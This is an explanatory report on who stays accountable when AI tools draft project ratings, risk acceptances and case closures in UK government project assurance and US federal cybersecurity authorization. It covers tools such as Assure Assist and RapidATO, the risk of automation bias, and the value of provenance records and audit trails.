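# Human accountability for AI-drafted ratings and risk decisions in government and finance

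## Who decides a rating or accepts a risk, and where an AI draft enters

Governments and financial firms rely on short written judgements for much of their business, such as a colour rating for a project, a grade for a borrower or a signed statement of security risk. Each judgement has an accountable person, a named individual who must answer for it and whom others can question or sanction. That person now often works from an AI draft, which is text, a proposed rating or a proposed decision that an AI system generates for a person to accept, change or reject. The person then gives a sign-off, the recorded act of adopting the rating, report or decision as their own. The sign-off does not show how long or how carefully the person weighed the evidence.

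Most of this drafting is routine. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), which advises audit and risk committees in UK public bodies, gives summarising long texts, writing meeting notes and drafting documents as examples of AI use in government. It names Microsoft's Copilot as the main approved tool in central departments. It also warns that mainstream software now routinely includes AI in the background, where users do not always notice it. An official can therefore sign a document without knowing that AI wrote any of it.

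### Ratings, risk acceptances and status decisions

A status rating is a short official judgement of how something stands, such as the colour the UK government gives a large project after a review. Under *Undertaking Project and Programme Assurance Reviews* (2026), guidance from the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA), a small team reads the project's papers, interviews the people involved and chooses one colour. Green means delivery to time, cost and quality looks highly likely. Amber means delivery looks feasible but significant problems need attention, and the project may continue only under conditions with deadlines. Red means success looks unachievable and the project should not enter its next phase until the problems are under control.

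The team only advises and cannot stop anything. A red rating goes to the Treasury and to the department's accounting officer, the head of the organisation, who answers for its operations and accounts. It should also lead to a follow-up review within 8 to 10 weeks. NISTA explains that the Treasury uses this review when it makes decisions at key approval points, so the rating bears on whether funding continues.

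A risk acceptance is a formal decision to go ahead knowing that a stated risk remains. Suppose an agency wants to switch on a new payroll system, but its testers find that some old accounts lack a second login check, which will take three months to fix. A senior official has to decide whether to pay staff through the flawed system in the meantime. In the US federal government, this is the authorizing official, who accepts the security risk of running an information system and whose approval allows the system to go live. Risk acceptance also exists outside computing. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP09. Risk Acceptance* deals with military needs that expose personnel to dangers no civilian employer would tolerate, and it requires people at the appropriate level of seniority to decide whether to tolerate them.

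A status decision moves a case from one state to another, most often from open to closed. For example, a bank's monitoring software raises an alert because a customer has paid in cash five times in a week. An analyst looks, sees that the customer runs a market stall, and closes the alert. The bank sends no report to the authorities, and probably nobody looks at those deposits again. Similarly, once an auditor closes a finding, nobody chases the department that had to fix the fault. These decisions are small and numerous, and errors in them are easy to miss because a wrongly closed alert gives nobody a reason to complain, whereas a project team will usually contest a red rating that it thinks is wrong.

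### Preparing, proposing and deciding

For each of these judgements, someone prepares the evidence, someone proposes a judgement, and someone makes it. Organisations have often deliberately given these jobs to different people. In *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out such a process for federal systems. Assessors test the security measures, the system's owner helps assemble the findings into a package, and the authorizing official then decides. NIST encourages agencies to build the package with automated tools wherever feasible, but says that explicit acceptance of the risk "cannot be delegated to other officials within the organization".

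The UK review team decides the colour rating, but that rating is only advice to the people who decide whether the project continues. An AI system that proposes the colour therefore informs the team's rating directly, and informs the decision about money only through that rating.

Software tends to merge proposing a rating and deciding it into one step. A single screen can show a summary of the evidence, a suggested rating and a button marked "approve". One click then completes both, and the only record may be a name and a time.

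Management guidance distinguishes between the person responsible for a task and the person accountable for it. Designing Buildings, an online reference for the construction industry, quotes UK government guidance from 2021 under which the responsible person carries out the task, and several people can share that responsibility. The accountable person is ultimately answerable, has the power to say yes or no, and cannot share or delegate that accountability. The NSW Public Service Commission's *RACI model template*, a form that Australian officials use to assign roles, makes the same distinction. The UK government's *Functional Standards Common Glossary* is a little looser, since it allows tiers of accountability with one person above another. In practice, the person at the top remains accountable. The accounting officer of the UK's science and technology department says in a statement from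 DSIT (2025) that they may delegate responsibility but that "primary accountability for the use of public money rests with me".

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what they did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An AI system cannot be the accountable actor under this definition, because although a language model can generate an explanation on request, no parliament or regulator can discipline it. An official who hands the summarising to a machine is still accountable, but will have little to explain to the forum if their reasons came from a draft they barely read.

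### Four points at which a draft can enter

Engineers have long treated automation as a matter of degree. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes ten levels that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000, from a computer that offers no help to one that makes every decision without human input. Four levels are enough for written judgements. A reviewer might, for example, have to rate a hospital records project from 200 pages of documents and 20 interviews.

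1. The AI system summarises the evidence. The reviewer reads five pages in place of 200 and forms a view.
2. The AI system writes the reasons. The reviewer has settled on amber, and the tool produces the paragraphs that justify it.
3. The AI system proposes the rating. Next to the summary stands a line that reads "suggested: amber".
4. The AI system fills in the rating field. The form opens with amber already selected, and the reviewer can change it or press "save".

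When an AI draft only summarises the evidence, the reviewer still has to choose a colour rating. They may misread the summary, and it may leave out the one interview in which an engineer doubted the launch date. When the draft proposes amber, the reviewer only has to decide whether amber is wrong. Agreeing takes no effort, but disagreeing takes time, an argument and possibly a conversation with a manager who wants to know why the reviewer departed from the tool. If the tool fills in the rating field in advance, the reviewer need not even agree. A reviewer who accepts the rating after a day on the evidence leaves the same database entry as one who did nothing.

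Pressure on ratings predates AI. *Stage Gate Assessments*, a bulletin from the Infrastructure and Projects Authority (IPA), NISTA's predecessor, told review teams that some ratings had given too much weight to what the project's owner wanted, and that some had taken account of the harm a red rating might do to the project. Its remedy was a single rating based on the evidence at the time of the review, with a clear explanation, especially where the choice between two colours is close. An AI-suggested colour seems most likely to change the result in these close cases, and a language model can easily write a clear explanation for whichever colour the user picks.

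An AI-drafted summary can also do harm, because an omission is harder to notice than a bad suggestion. A reviewer can disagree with a proposed "amber" rating, but can't object that the summary left out an interview they don't know took place. Going back to the sources will fix a poor summary, but a reviewer may defer to a proposed or pre-filled rating even when they have the right evidence.

### Automation bias, provenance records and audit trails

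Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other available evidence shows it is wrong. A reviewer shows this bias by accepting an AI's amber rating when an appendix in front of them records a missed deadline, whereas a reviewer who was never told about the deadline lacks information. Elish summarises research on pilots that describes related effects. Pilots' awareness generally falls as automation rises, their skills fade when the machine takes over, and they do not necessarily use the time it frees to make better judgements. The comparison is loose because an official at a desk has far more time than a pilot in an emergency, and only experiments on reviewers can show how strong the effect is in offices. The National Audit Office suggests that audit committees ask whether their organisation is identifying and reducing overreliance on automation.

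A provenance record shows which parts of a document came from an AI system, what sources the system used, and who changed or approved those parts. For the hospital project, it might show that the tool generated the fourth paragraph from three interview notes, that the reviewer struck out one sentence, and that the team leader approved the rest. Without such a record, a reader of the finished report cannot reliably tell the reviewer's words from the machine's. Asking the author afterwards is a poor substitute because people do not always notice the AI functions in their software.

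An audit trail is a time-ordered log of actions on a record, kept so that someone else can check them later. One of the definitions in NIST's *audit trail* entry calls for enough detail to reconstruct the sequence of events from beginning to result. For a rating, the trail might show that the reviewer opened the file at 10:02, changed amber to red at 10:40 and signed at 10:41. A provenance record instead shows where the words came from. An organisation can easily have one without the other, and so be able to prove who signed the rating but not who wrote the reasons for it. Both depend on keeping the early versions. NIST already applies this rule to security assessments, where assessors who retest a repaired weakness add their new findings but leave the original results unchanged. If an organisation overwrites the AI draft with the final text, nobody can later calculate the override rate,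 which is the share of AI proposals that the human reviewer changes or rejects.

### The moral crumple zone

Even good records do not settle whether it is fair to blame the person who signed. Madeleine Clare Elish, then at the Data & Society research institute, gave this problem its best-known name, the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, despite having had limited control over what the system did.

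Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the level of cooling water in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank that stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. The presidential commission found systemic causes, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

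Elish's account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people, is closer to the situation of someone who reviews AI drafts. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the aircraft's computers handed control back to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automation. They had about four minutes to recover the aircraft by hand. Elish notes that US regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so any failure after that counts as the pilot's. A supplier who attaches the notice "a human must review all outputs" to a drafting tool creates much the same arrangement, because the tool's mistakes are recorded as the reviewer's failures.

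Blame does not always fall this way. In the 1980s a software fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed the computer and its manufacturer. Elish's explanation is that the technicians could not see the fault and that months of investigation had taken place before the press took up the story. Someone who signs an AI draft usually has neither protection. They could in principle have checked the sources, so they are easy to blame even if they had 40 drafts to clear that day.

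Elish writes about public blame after American news events and leaves legal liability aside, so her argument applies to paperwork only by analogy. She accepts that automated flight has made air travel much safer, and she thinks it reasonable that humans should answer for what happens, since machines cannot. She objects when an organisation spreads control across designers, managers and software but leaves the responsibility with one person. She also draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 listed "blaming the computer" among the barriers to accountability. An official who had the time and the evidence can blame a draft, just as a supplier can blame an official.

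### Four questions for any case

Judging whether a signer was a scapegoat, was negligent, or did the job properly requires facts about the particular workflow. Four questions cover most of those facts.

1. What does the AI system draft? A tool that summarises interviews and a tool that fills in the rating may carry the same label, "assistant", and they leave the reviewer in very different positions.
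2. Who decides? The answer should be a named person with the authority to refuse, and it should say which judgement is theirs, since the person who sets a rating is often someone other than the person who acts on it.
3. What does the organisation record? A name and a date prove that someone signed. The original draft, the changes to it and the reviewer's own reasons come closer to proving that someone thought.
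4. Who can check? Bovens's forum needs access to the record and enough independence to use it. The checker is making a judgement too: the *Functional Standards Common Glossary* defines an overall audit opinion as the professional judgement of the chief audit executive, and if an AI system drafted that opinion, someone has to put the same four questions to the auditor.

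## Project ratings in the UK government: review teams and the Assure Assist tool

The UK government sends its largest projects through assurance reviews, in which experienced people from outside each project check whether it can deliver what it promised. NISTA, a unit of the Treasury, runs the reviews of the most complex and risky projects. These reviews inform the Treasury's funding decisions, the award of contracts and the launch of new services, and have sometimes stopped failing programmes, according to NISTA's *Becoming an Assurance Reviewer for the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority* (2026).

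NISTA now has two AI tools for this work. Assure Assist analyses a project's documents and suggests what the reviewers should look into. The Early Warning System predicts which projects may come to be rated red.

### How a review team reaches a colour

For a high-risk project, a reviewer should have about eight years of relevant experience and a team leader about ten. The leader should also be a peer of the senior responsible owner, the official accountable for the project. NISTA notes that most reviews set aside one day for reading. The team then interviews people who may include users, suppliers and ministers, and writes its report to a tight deadline.

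The report's main rating is the Stage Gate Assessment, a colour that shows whether the review team thinks success is highly likely (green), feasible (amber) or apparently unachievable (red). Under NISTA's *Guide to Preparing an Assurance Review Report*, a project rated amber must report back to NISTA and the Treasury as it meets each condition, and a project rated red may need a new budget and timetable.

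After a red rating, NISTA schedules the follow-up review within 12 weeks under this guide and within 8 to 10 weeks under its general guidance. It tells teams not to let the consequences of a rating influence the colour, but accepts that those consequences may change the conversation with the project's owner.

To help teams choose a rating, NISTA describes ten indicators of a project's health. They cover schedule, cost, benefits, scope, governance, skills, management processes, dependence on outside bodies, the organisation's readiness to change, and a set of design principles for infrastructure. Each indicator has its own definitions of red, amber and green. For example, the schedule indicator is amber if a late project has a realistic plan to catch up, and red if it probably needs a new plan.

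### A judgement that "is not a calculation"

Each of the ten indicators has three possible colours, and NISTA allows reviewers to score them informally but does not expect them to record the results. It reminds them that the assessment "is not a calculation". How much each indicator matters depends on the project's stage. Unclear scope may dominate the rating of a project that has not finished its business case, whereas a shortage of skilled staff may count for more once building has started. NISTA also warns that a project can do many things excellently and still deserve a low rating because those things do not fit together. When the evidence is inconclusive, the team has to use its professional judgement.

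Suppose nine of the ten indicators for a hospital records project look green, but the tenth is red because the project needs patient data from an older system that another organisation plans to switch off four months before the launch. The average would be comfortably green, but an experienced reviewer might well rate the project red, since there would be no records to load. If the other organisation agreed in an interview to wait, the same reviewer might settle on amber, depending on how far they believed a promise that was not in any document.

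A tool that proposes a colour by adding up the indicators does the calculation that NISTA rules out. A tool that learns from past ratings will tend to repeat the habits of earlier review teams. NISTA's predecessor found that some of those teams had given undue weight to the owner's wishes. A general-purpose language model could read the whole file and propose a colour, but nobody could tell from its explanation how much each piece of evidence had affected the rating.

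Relying more on calculation would have some advantages. Two teams with the same evidence may choose different colours, while a fixed formula would treat both projects alike, and anyone could check its result by redoing the sum. Human judgement is more flexible but cannot be checked this way. An auditor can examine only the team's written reasoning, and NISTA asks for a clear relationship between the risks in the report and the colour. A team that accepted a machine's amber rating could meet this requirement by accepting the machine's reasons as well. NISTA expects no record of the indicator scores, so the auditor would have no intermediate steps to compare with the final rating.

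### From 150 documents to a list of questions

Assure Assist helps with the reading that comes before the interviews. No published description of the tool mentions it proposing a colour rating. NISTA developed it under the name Scout with the prime minister's office, the Cabinet Office and the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence. Government Project Delivery, the cross-government body for the project profession, now calls it Assure Assist.

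The process has five steps.

1. The software takes in the project's documents. NISTA's *Scout*, an archived page about the tool, describes bundles of up to 150 items that take review teams days to analyse.
2. It splits the documents into short segments, generates summaries and stores the results in a vector database, which can find passages by similarity of meaning as well as by exact words. This takes less than five minutes, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Scout (GOV.UK)* (2025), a directory entry about the tool.
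3. One module compares the documents with the handbooks that guide human reviewers. Another looks for connections across documents. It might, for instance, pair a progress report that calls a supplier punctual with board minutes that record a delay.
4. The tool ranks its findings and shows the most relevant and certain ones first, so that reviewers do not drown in them.
5. Each finding links to the page it came from. The reviewer can open that page in a document viewer or put further questions to a chatbot.

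This design resembles retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first fetches relevant passages and a language model then writes an answer from them. (Engineers shorten the term to RAG, which officials use for red-amber-green.)

The page links are the best safeguard in the design because a reviewer who doubts a finding can check it in seconds. But they don't help reviewers spot what the tool has missed, such as a worrying paragraph on page 60 of an annex.

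The ranking may also cause trouble because early signs of failure are often uncertain, such as one engineer's doubt in one meeting's minutes. A list that ranks findings by certainty could easily place a missing signature above that doubt, although the doubt matters far more. Reviewers short of time will probably read the top of the list most carefully. The team still chooses the colour, but the tool influences which questions the team asks and therefore what evidence it has.

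Some of the documents may themselves come from an AI system. *Hacking major projects* (Grindlay, 2026) describes Cub, a prototype that Grindlay and her colleagues on NISTA's data team built in a day at a government hackathon. Cub turns a project's first scoping papers into a full plan with a live register of risks. If projects start to use such a tool, Assure Assist could end up comparing an AI-drafted risk register with NISTA's handbooks. The register would probably look complete because Cub follows official good practice, so its completeness would be weak evidence that anyone on the project had thought about the risks.

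The finished report is unlikely to show what the tool contributed. NISTA's sample table for recommendations has columns for the priority, the recommendation, the evidence, the type of problem and the timing, but none for whether the point first came from a reviewer or a tool. To find out, an auditor would need the tool's original list of findings, and it is unclear from the public descriptions whether NISTA keeps that list.

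### What 92.5% accuracy measures

Government Project Delivery reports that Assure Assist had finished beta testing by June 2025 and identified appropriate lines of enquiry with 92.5% accuracy. A line of enquiry is a topic the team decides to pursue, such as whether the hospital project has trained enough staff. In an earlier post, Government Project Delivery (2025) described the result as over 90% accuracy in mimicking human judgement and said the tool helps teams halve their preparation time.

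The trials were fairly small. Apolitical, an online network for public servants, mentions six departments and a mix of live and recently completed reviews. The Government Analysis Function's *Unlocking the potential of major projects' data*, a case study about NISTA's data team, puts the number of major projects reviewed at 11. Government Project Delivery now calls the tool stable and "ready to support" reviews in the government's main portfolio, but that description does not show how many teams use it. NISTA's August 2026 guidance for new reviewers does not mention the tool.

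None of these accounts explains how the testers scored accuracy, and different tests could produce the same percentage. A score of 92.5% could mean, for example, that the tool proposed 40 lines of enquiry and experts judged 37 of them appropriate, in which case the experts may never have asked what the tool left out. It could also mean that the tool found 37 of the 40 lines of enquiry that human reviewers had already raised. The three it missed might be trivial, or one of them might be the reason the human team chose a red rating.

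The published figure does not separate concluded reviews from live ones. A concluded review offers a fair comparison if the human team finished its work without the tool. In a live review, the team may have seen the tool's suggestions before settling on its own questions, so some of the agreement could come from the tool's influence.

Measuring agreement with human reviewers also limits what the test can show. If reviewers tend to overlook, for example, whether frontline staff want a new system, a tool that overlooks it too will score well. A useful question that no reviewer had thought of might even count as an error.

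The time saving is easier to believe, because software gets through text faster than people do. Its value depends on how reviewers read the documents before. A reviewer with 150 documents and one eight-hour day has just over three minutes for each, and three reviewers splitting the bundle have less than ten. They could not realistically read every page carefully in that time, so a ranked list with links may well be better than a hurried skim. An evaluation should compare the tool with how reviewers actually read.

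According to Apolitical, the Assure Assist tool enables more reviews. If teams use the time it saves this way, more projects would get some scrutiny, which is worth having, but each reviewer would have no more time to catch what the tool missed. A team could instead use the time for an extra interview or to check the tool's sources.

The published results do not cover whether the colour ratings improved, and NISTA's case for the tool does not help answer this. On its page, NISTA said that 89% of major projects had an amber or red rating for on-time delivery in 2023, and took this as a sign of critical inefficiencies in the review process. That figure does not establish that the reviews were inefficient, because it may mean that the projects are in trouble and the reviewers have noticed.

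Testing the colour ratings against results would take a long time, because infrastructure and construction projects in the government's portfolio last 14.8 years on average, according to NISTA's annual report on major projects (2026). It would be quicker to give the same closed case to several teams, some with the tool and some without, and compare the problems they found and the colours they chose. Counting the serious problems that only the unaided teams found would be more informative than another overall percentage.

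The Civic Tech Field Guide lists the tool as open source. Outsiders could examine the code to see how the software splits documents and ranks findings, but they would also need the test documents and scoring rules to reproduce the 92.5% figure.

### The Early Warning System

The Early Warning System flags major projects at risk of moving to red. It uses the data that departments already send NISTA on each project every quarter, whereas Assure Assist uses documents. Grindlay, NISTA's lead data scientist, describes it as a machine-learning tool and lists it separately from Scout. NISTA launched the system in the year to March 2026 and is now building it into its review processes. NISTA says the system has already helped to forecast the health of projects, particularly those NISTA is not actively monitoring, but gives no accuracy figure.

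An overall accuracy figure might not help much. At the end of March 2026 the portfolio held 189 projects, of which 29 were green, 109 amber and 34 red, with 17 exempt from a published rating. A tool that never predicted red would correctly classify about 80% of the rated projects as red or not red. The Early Warning System has a harder task, because it has to identify the projects that will move to red, and some of the 34 were already red the year before. NISTA would need to publish how many new reds the system missed and how many of the projects it flagged did not turn red.

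The system also predicts a project's rating, which is not quite the same as predicting failure. Many of the ratings in the data come from the projects' own senior responsible owners. If an owner keeps reporting amber while the project is failing, the data will show a steady amber rating. A model trained on these records may learn what makes owners admit problems as well as what causes them.

When a team reviews a project that the system has flagged, its rating is still formally independent, because its members work outside the project and can choose any colour. It is less clear that the rating works as a second opinion, which is valuable because the second person may make different mistakes from the first. A team that starts from the flag may read ambiguous evidence as confirming it. It may also count the same evidence twice, once in the project's own papers and again in a forecast that draws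 on the same history.

The team also has an incentive to rate a flagged project red. If it chooses amber and the project later collapses, people will ask why it ignored the warning. If it chooses red and the project recovers, it can say that the rating prompted the recovery. The red rating may then be recorded as a correct prediction, which would make the system look more accurate than it is.

Still, reviewers could reasonably want to see the forecast. NISTA asks them to judge a project's prospects from its past progress, present state and plans, and a forecast based on many earlier projects is relevant to that. It could correct a team's optimism after a day with a charming and confident project owner. Withholding it could also make the reviewers' judgement worse.

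Whether the review team forms its own view depends largely on when it sees the system's forecast. If NISTA uses the forecast only to decide which projects to review, the team can judge the project independently, although it may guess why it has been called in. If the team does see the forecast, it could record a provisional colour rating beforehand and any change afterwards. NISTA says it is building the system into reviews but does not say when reviewers see the forecast.

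### When the owner rates the project

The independence of these ratings was a problem before any AI tool was introduced. The colour ratings in NISTA's annual report are called delivery confidence assessments, and each project's senior responsible owner supplies one every quarter. NISTA publishes its own rating if, in the previous six months, it has actively supported the project or the project has had an independent review. Otherwise it publishes the owner's. In the foreword, the minister calls the report an independent assessment of delivery risk and then says that it shows where projects stand "as reported by departments".

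The Lower Thames Crossing, a £10 billion road scheme, shows how the two kinds of rating can differ. Its owner rated it green in March 2026, mainly because the government had committed £1.66 billion of additional public funding (Highways Magazine, 2026). The published rating was amber. The magazine does not report who chose amber, but NISTA's rule suggests that NISTA replaced the owner's rating with its own. Outsiders can see the disagreement and the owner's side of it because the department also published the owner's reasoning.

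Australia has the same problem with its large digital projects, which receive delivery confidence ratings on a five-level scale from high to low. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Assessing Delivery Confidence of Digital Projects* (2024), which the agency has since updated, these ratings come from assurance by people independent of both the delivery team and the senior official responsible. But in the agency's *Major digital projects list*, if no independent assessment is available, the agency leading the project rates its own project.

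The Australian guidance is closer to a scoring grid than NISTA's. It gives five graded descriptions for each factor to make ratings more consistent. For support from senior executives, the top level describes leaders who encourage a culture open to bad news, and the bottom level includes defensiveness or resistance to scrutiny. A language model could match documents to these descriptions quite easily, but defensive executives seldom describe themselves that way in writing. The guidance recommends that assessors attend team and board meetings to see the project at work, while a tool like Assure Assist can only read the minutes.

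Australia's recent figures also show that ratings are hard to interpret when different people gave them. Among projects in the top two tiers, the share rated medium-low or low fell from 14.8% in 2025 to 8.3% in 2026, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *How the Australian Government's digital projects are performing* (2026). The share with an independent rating rose over the same period, according to its *Making the performance of digital projects more transparent* (2026). If agencies rate their own projects too favourably, more independent ratings should have led to more low ratings, other things being equal.

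Other factors probably changed too. The projects may have improved, and the agency argues that visible, independently tested ratings make departments plan more deliberately and raise risks earlier. The mix of projects may also have changed, since the Digital Transformation Agency's *Executive summary* (2026) says that all projects in the top two tiers now report a rating. To separate these explanations, an auditor would have to follow the same projects from year to year and know whether the agency or an outsider chose each rating.

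## Federal cybersecurity in the United States: the official who accepts the risk

In US federal agencies, the authorizing official makes the final decision on whether a computer system is secure enough to use, whereas UK review teams only advise on a project and leave the funding decision to others. The official's approval is called an authorization to operate. If the official refuses it, the agency can't use the system and must halt it if it is already running.

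Agencies prepare for this decision by following the Risk Management Framework, the current version of which NIST published in December 2018. The framework helps them comply with a federal law that makes agency heads and chief information officers responsible for protecting government systems, as Carroll (2026) explains in *Outpaced*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

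### The package and the decision

The authorizing official works from a package of documents. The core package in NIST's framework has four parts.

- The security plan describes the system and its controls, which are safeguards such as login checks, backups and rules on who may see what.
- The assessment report gives the results of tests on those controls. An assessor checks whether each control works and judges how severe any fault is. The authorizing official decides how independent this assessor must be.
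- The plan of action and milestones lists the weaknesses that the agency still has to fix, with the work, resources and dates for each repair.
- The executive summary condenses the rest.

Packages can be very long. Several hundred controls apply to most military and intelligence systems, according to Carroll, and the project team has to document every one. Few senior officials are likely to read a whole package, so the wording of the executive summary matters a great deal.

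The official can approve the system, refuse it, or approve it with conditions. For example, they might let a system run for three months with only a few users while engineers finish a repair. The decision document records the decision, its conditions, its end date or review schedule, and any events that would reopen it. NIST's list of the document's contents does not include the official's reasons. An auditor can see the decision and which documents the official had, but may have to infer the official's reasoning from text that other people or tools wrote.

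NIST also lets an agency leave an unrepaired weakness out of its plan of action if the official accepts it as residual risk, meaning risk that remains after security measures are in place. The weakness stays in the assessment report and the agency should keep monitoring it, but it has no repair date.

### What the official may delegate

NIST lets the authorizing official appoint a representative to do the daily work. The representative can take over everything except "the authorization decision and signing of the associated authorization decision document", which NIST equates with accepting the risk. Only government personnel, not contractors, can be authorizing officials.

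| Task | Who may do it | What NIST lets software do |
|---|---|---|
| Write the security plan | System owner | Support the drafting |
| Test the controls and report on them | Assessor | Generate the report |
| Determine the level of risk | Authorizing official or representative | Supply current security data |
| Choose between repairing a weakness and accepting it | Authorizing official or representative, but only the official can accept it | Store the findings and their history |
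| Authorize the system and sign | Authorizing official only | Send out the conditions of approval |

The representative may even finalise the determination of risk, so an official could receive a finished analysis with a recommendation to approve and only sign it. But NIST makes the official responsible for reviewing and understanding the assessor's findings, as well as for accepting the risk. The package need not, however, contain evidence that the official understood those findings.

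Ongoing authorization can leave even less evidence. Under this approach, the official reviews data from monitoring tools at set intervals instead of waiting for an approval to expire. NIST lets each organisation decide how formally the official must acknowledge that the risk is still acceptable, so a click on a dashboard might be enough.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main US public health insurance programmes, says its chief information officer is the authorizing official and must sign the authorization for every system in live use. It makes no provision for anyone else to take over this responsibility. The authorization package must include seven documents, among them a privacy assessment and a plan for keeping services going in an emergency. The system's owner, its developer and several security and privacy specialists review the package before it goes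 to the agency's head of information security and finally to the chief information officer.

An authorization at CMS usually lasts three years unless the system changes significantly. The agency has more than 250 systems, so if each came up for renewal every three years, the chief information officer would make over 80 of these decisions a year, or about one every three working days, on top of running the agency's technology. The officer would have to rely on the earlier reviewers, who may assume that someone else checked the details.

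### RapidATO: finding text to reuse

The documents in the package are slow to write, and CMS began using AI to speed up the work by looking for text it already had. CMS's *AI in Action*, an undated account of its RapidATO project, starts with a team that could not wait the usual three to nine months for an authorization. Gus Borjas, a cyber risk adviser at the agency, searched more than 100,000 pages by hand for descriptions of similar technology that CMS had already approved. He drew on about 250 security plans, and the team got its authorization in one month.

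RapidATO automates that search with two kinds of machine learning. One groups similar passages from all of the agency's security plans without human guidance. The other learns from plans that an expert has marked up, then looks for similar passages. Specialists turn the good candidates from both into standard text for other teams to reuse. The software finds and sorts existing text and does not write new text as a language model would. CMS praises RapidATO's accuracy but gives no figure.

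This is a fairly careful use of AI, since an expert works on each standard passage before anyone can copy it. The main danger is that a passage can be true of one system and false of another. Suppose a standard passage says that staff lose access on the day they leave. This is true of a team whose manager reports departures every evening, but not of one whose manager sends a list once a month. Software can confirm from the teams' documents that they use identical login technology, but how often each manager reports departures may not be written down anywhere.

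Carroll writes that authorizations cover the people and processes around a system as well as its technology, so the same software currently needs a separate authorization when a different unit uses it for a different mission. Standard text is therefore safer for describing how a product encrypts data than for describing what staff do.

### Machine-readable packages and FedRAMP

NIST developed the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a format for turning compliance documents into structured data. An answer about login checks that might be a paragraph on page 140 of an ordinary document becomes a labelled OSCAL entry that software can find, compare with an earlier version and copy into another agency's package. A program can easily check that every control has an entry, but a complete entry can still be false.

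Carroll wants the government to require OSCAL for all authorization packages, and she wants AI tools to fill in standard forms from data about a system's design. One practitioner told her that AI is already drawing on project data to show how a system meets each control. She also suggests AI could translate the structured data back into readable text for the official's staff. The staff might then read only one AI system's summary of an entry written by another, without seeing the original entry or the evidence.

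The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses each cloud service once for the whole government, and hundreds of agencies can then use the results. An official in each agency must still accept the risk of using the service with that agency's data, and NIST gives this official the same level of responsibility as any other authorizing official.

FedRAMP's current automation effort, FedRAMP 20x, applies only to unclassified cloud services. According to Carroll, it aims for machine-readable security documents, software that validates the evidence, and AI-assisted assessment. FedRAMP considers failing to hire and keep enough staff its greatest risk, which helps explain the interest in automation.

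Automated evidence is harder to embellish than AI-written text, and it gives the official something specific to ask about. A cloud provider could have a language model write a paragraph saying that it enforces strong login checks throughout. It could instead send a reading taken that morning showing that 4,990 of its 5,000 accounts have a second login check, and the official could then ask about the other ten.

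Federal guidance encourages automation without drawing this distinction. In a footnote to its framework, NIST states the objective of automating every component of the package. NIST wrote this in 2018, before language models could produce a convincing justification for almost any claim. None of the seven documents CMS requires is a record of which passages software wrote. Carroll recommends AI-generated documents but does not propose labelling them.

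### One weakness, from scanner to signature

The example is again the agency whose new payroll system has old accounts without a second login check. The case is invented, but the framework allows each step.

1. A scanner lists 212 accounts that need only a password. The list is correct.
2. An AI tool reads the list and the security plan, and proposes a severity of "low". Its justification is that people with old accounts can see only their own payslips, so a thief with a stolen password could not redirect anyone's salary. The plan does say this. But since the team wrote it, the agency has given three of these account holders new jobs as payroll clerks, who can change the bank details of any employee.
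3. The assessor has two weeks for the whole system. She checks ten of the 212 accounts at random, sees only payslips, and adopts the AI draft in her report.
4. The system's owner recommends accepting the weakness. CMS, for one, describes acceptance as suitable when a repair would cost more than the potential harm, and the repair looks expensive if the harm is a few stolen payslips.
5. A second AI draft, the executive summary, mentions the accounts in one line about low-severity findings. The authorizing official reads it and signs. Because the official has accepted the risk, the weakness needs no entry in the plan of action.

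The mistake occurs at step 2, and nobody afterwards has much chance of noticing it. The assessor checked only ten accounts, chosen at random, and the chance that such a sample would miss all three clerks is (202/212) × (201/211) × (200/210), or about 86%. A search for every account with permission to change bank details would have found the clerks in minutes, but she saw nothing in the justification that gave her a reason to run one.

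NIST's rule about preserving original test results does not help here either, because the AI draft shaped the original result. Unless the agency kept that draft separately, an auditor will find a severity of "low" with the assessor's name on it and no sign that anyone considered a different severity.

The process is better at catching severity ratings that are too high than ratings that are too low. If the AI tool had rated harmless accounts "high", the system's owner would have had to pay for unnecessary repairs, and so would have had a good reason to object. NIST lets owners rebut findings in an addendum to the assessment report. A rating that is too low saves the owner money, and the people it could harm, here the agency's employees, do not see the report.

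A human assessor could have made the same mistake from the same outdated plan, but an AI tool might repeat it in every system whose plan is out of date, with a justification that reads equally well each time. If someone then steals the salaries, the official is clearly accountable. The official had more control than the pilots in Elish's description of the moral crumple zone, since they could have asked who holds these accounts today, but the one-line summary gave them no reason to do so.

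### The argument that the present process is already theatre

Carroll, a US military officer and former fellow at CSET, argues for more AI because she thinks the present process often produces paperwork without security. A good assessor needs to understand current threats, the software, the mission and the framework's rules, and very few people understand all four. Assessors without that knowledge complete their checklists but miss the risks, which she calls "compliance theater". She reports that some routinely ask teams with cloud-based systems for irrelevant documents about physical hardware.

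Some authorizing officials are responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff, so they tend to treat a complete and familiar-looking package as a sign of a careful team. Officials also have reason to be slow, because they may get into trouble if a system they approved is breached. Refusing or asking for more documents is safe for them, even if soldiers go without useful software in the meantime.

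Congress has tried to change these incentives for the military. Carroll describes a law for the 2026 fiscal year that sets deadlines for authorizations and requires written justification for delays. The law may reduce pointless waiting, but an official who doubts an AI-drafted justification and stops to investigate could now have to explain the delay in writing. Carroll mentions no matching duty to explain an approval.

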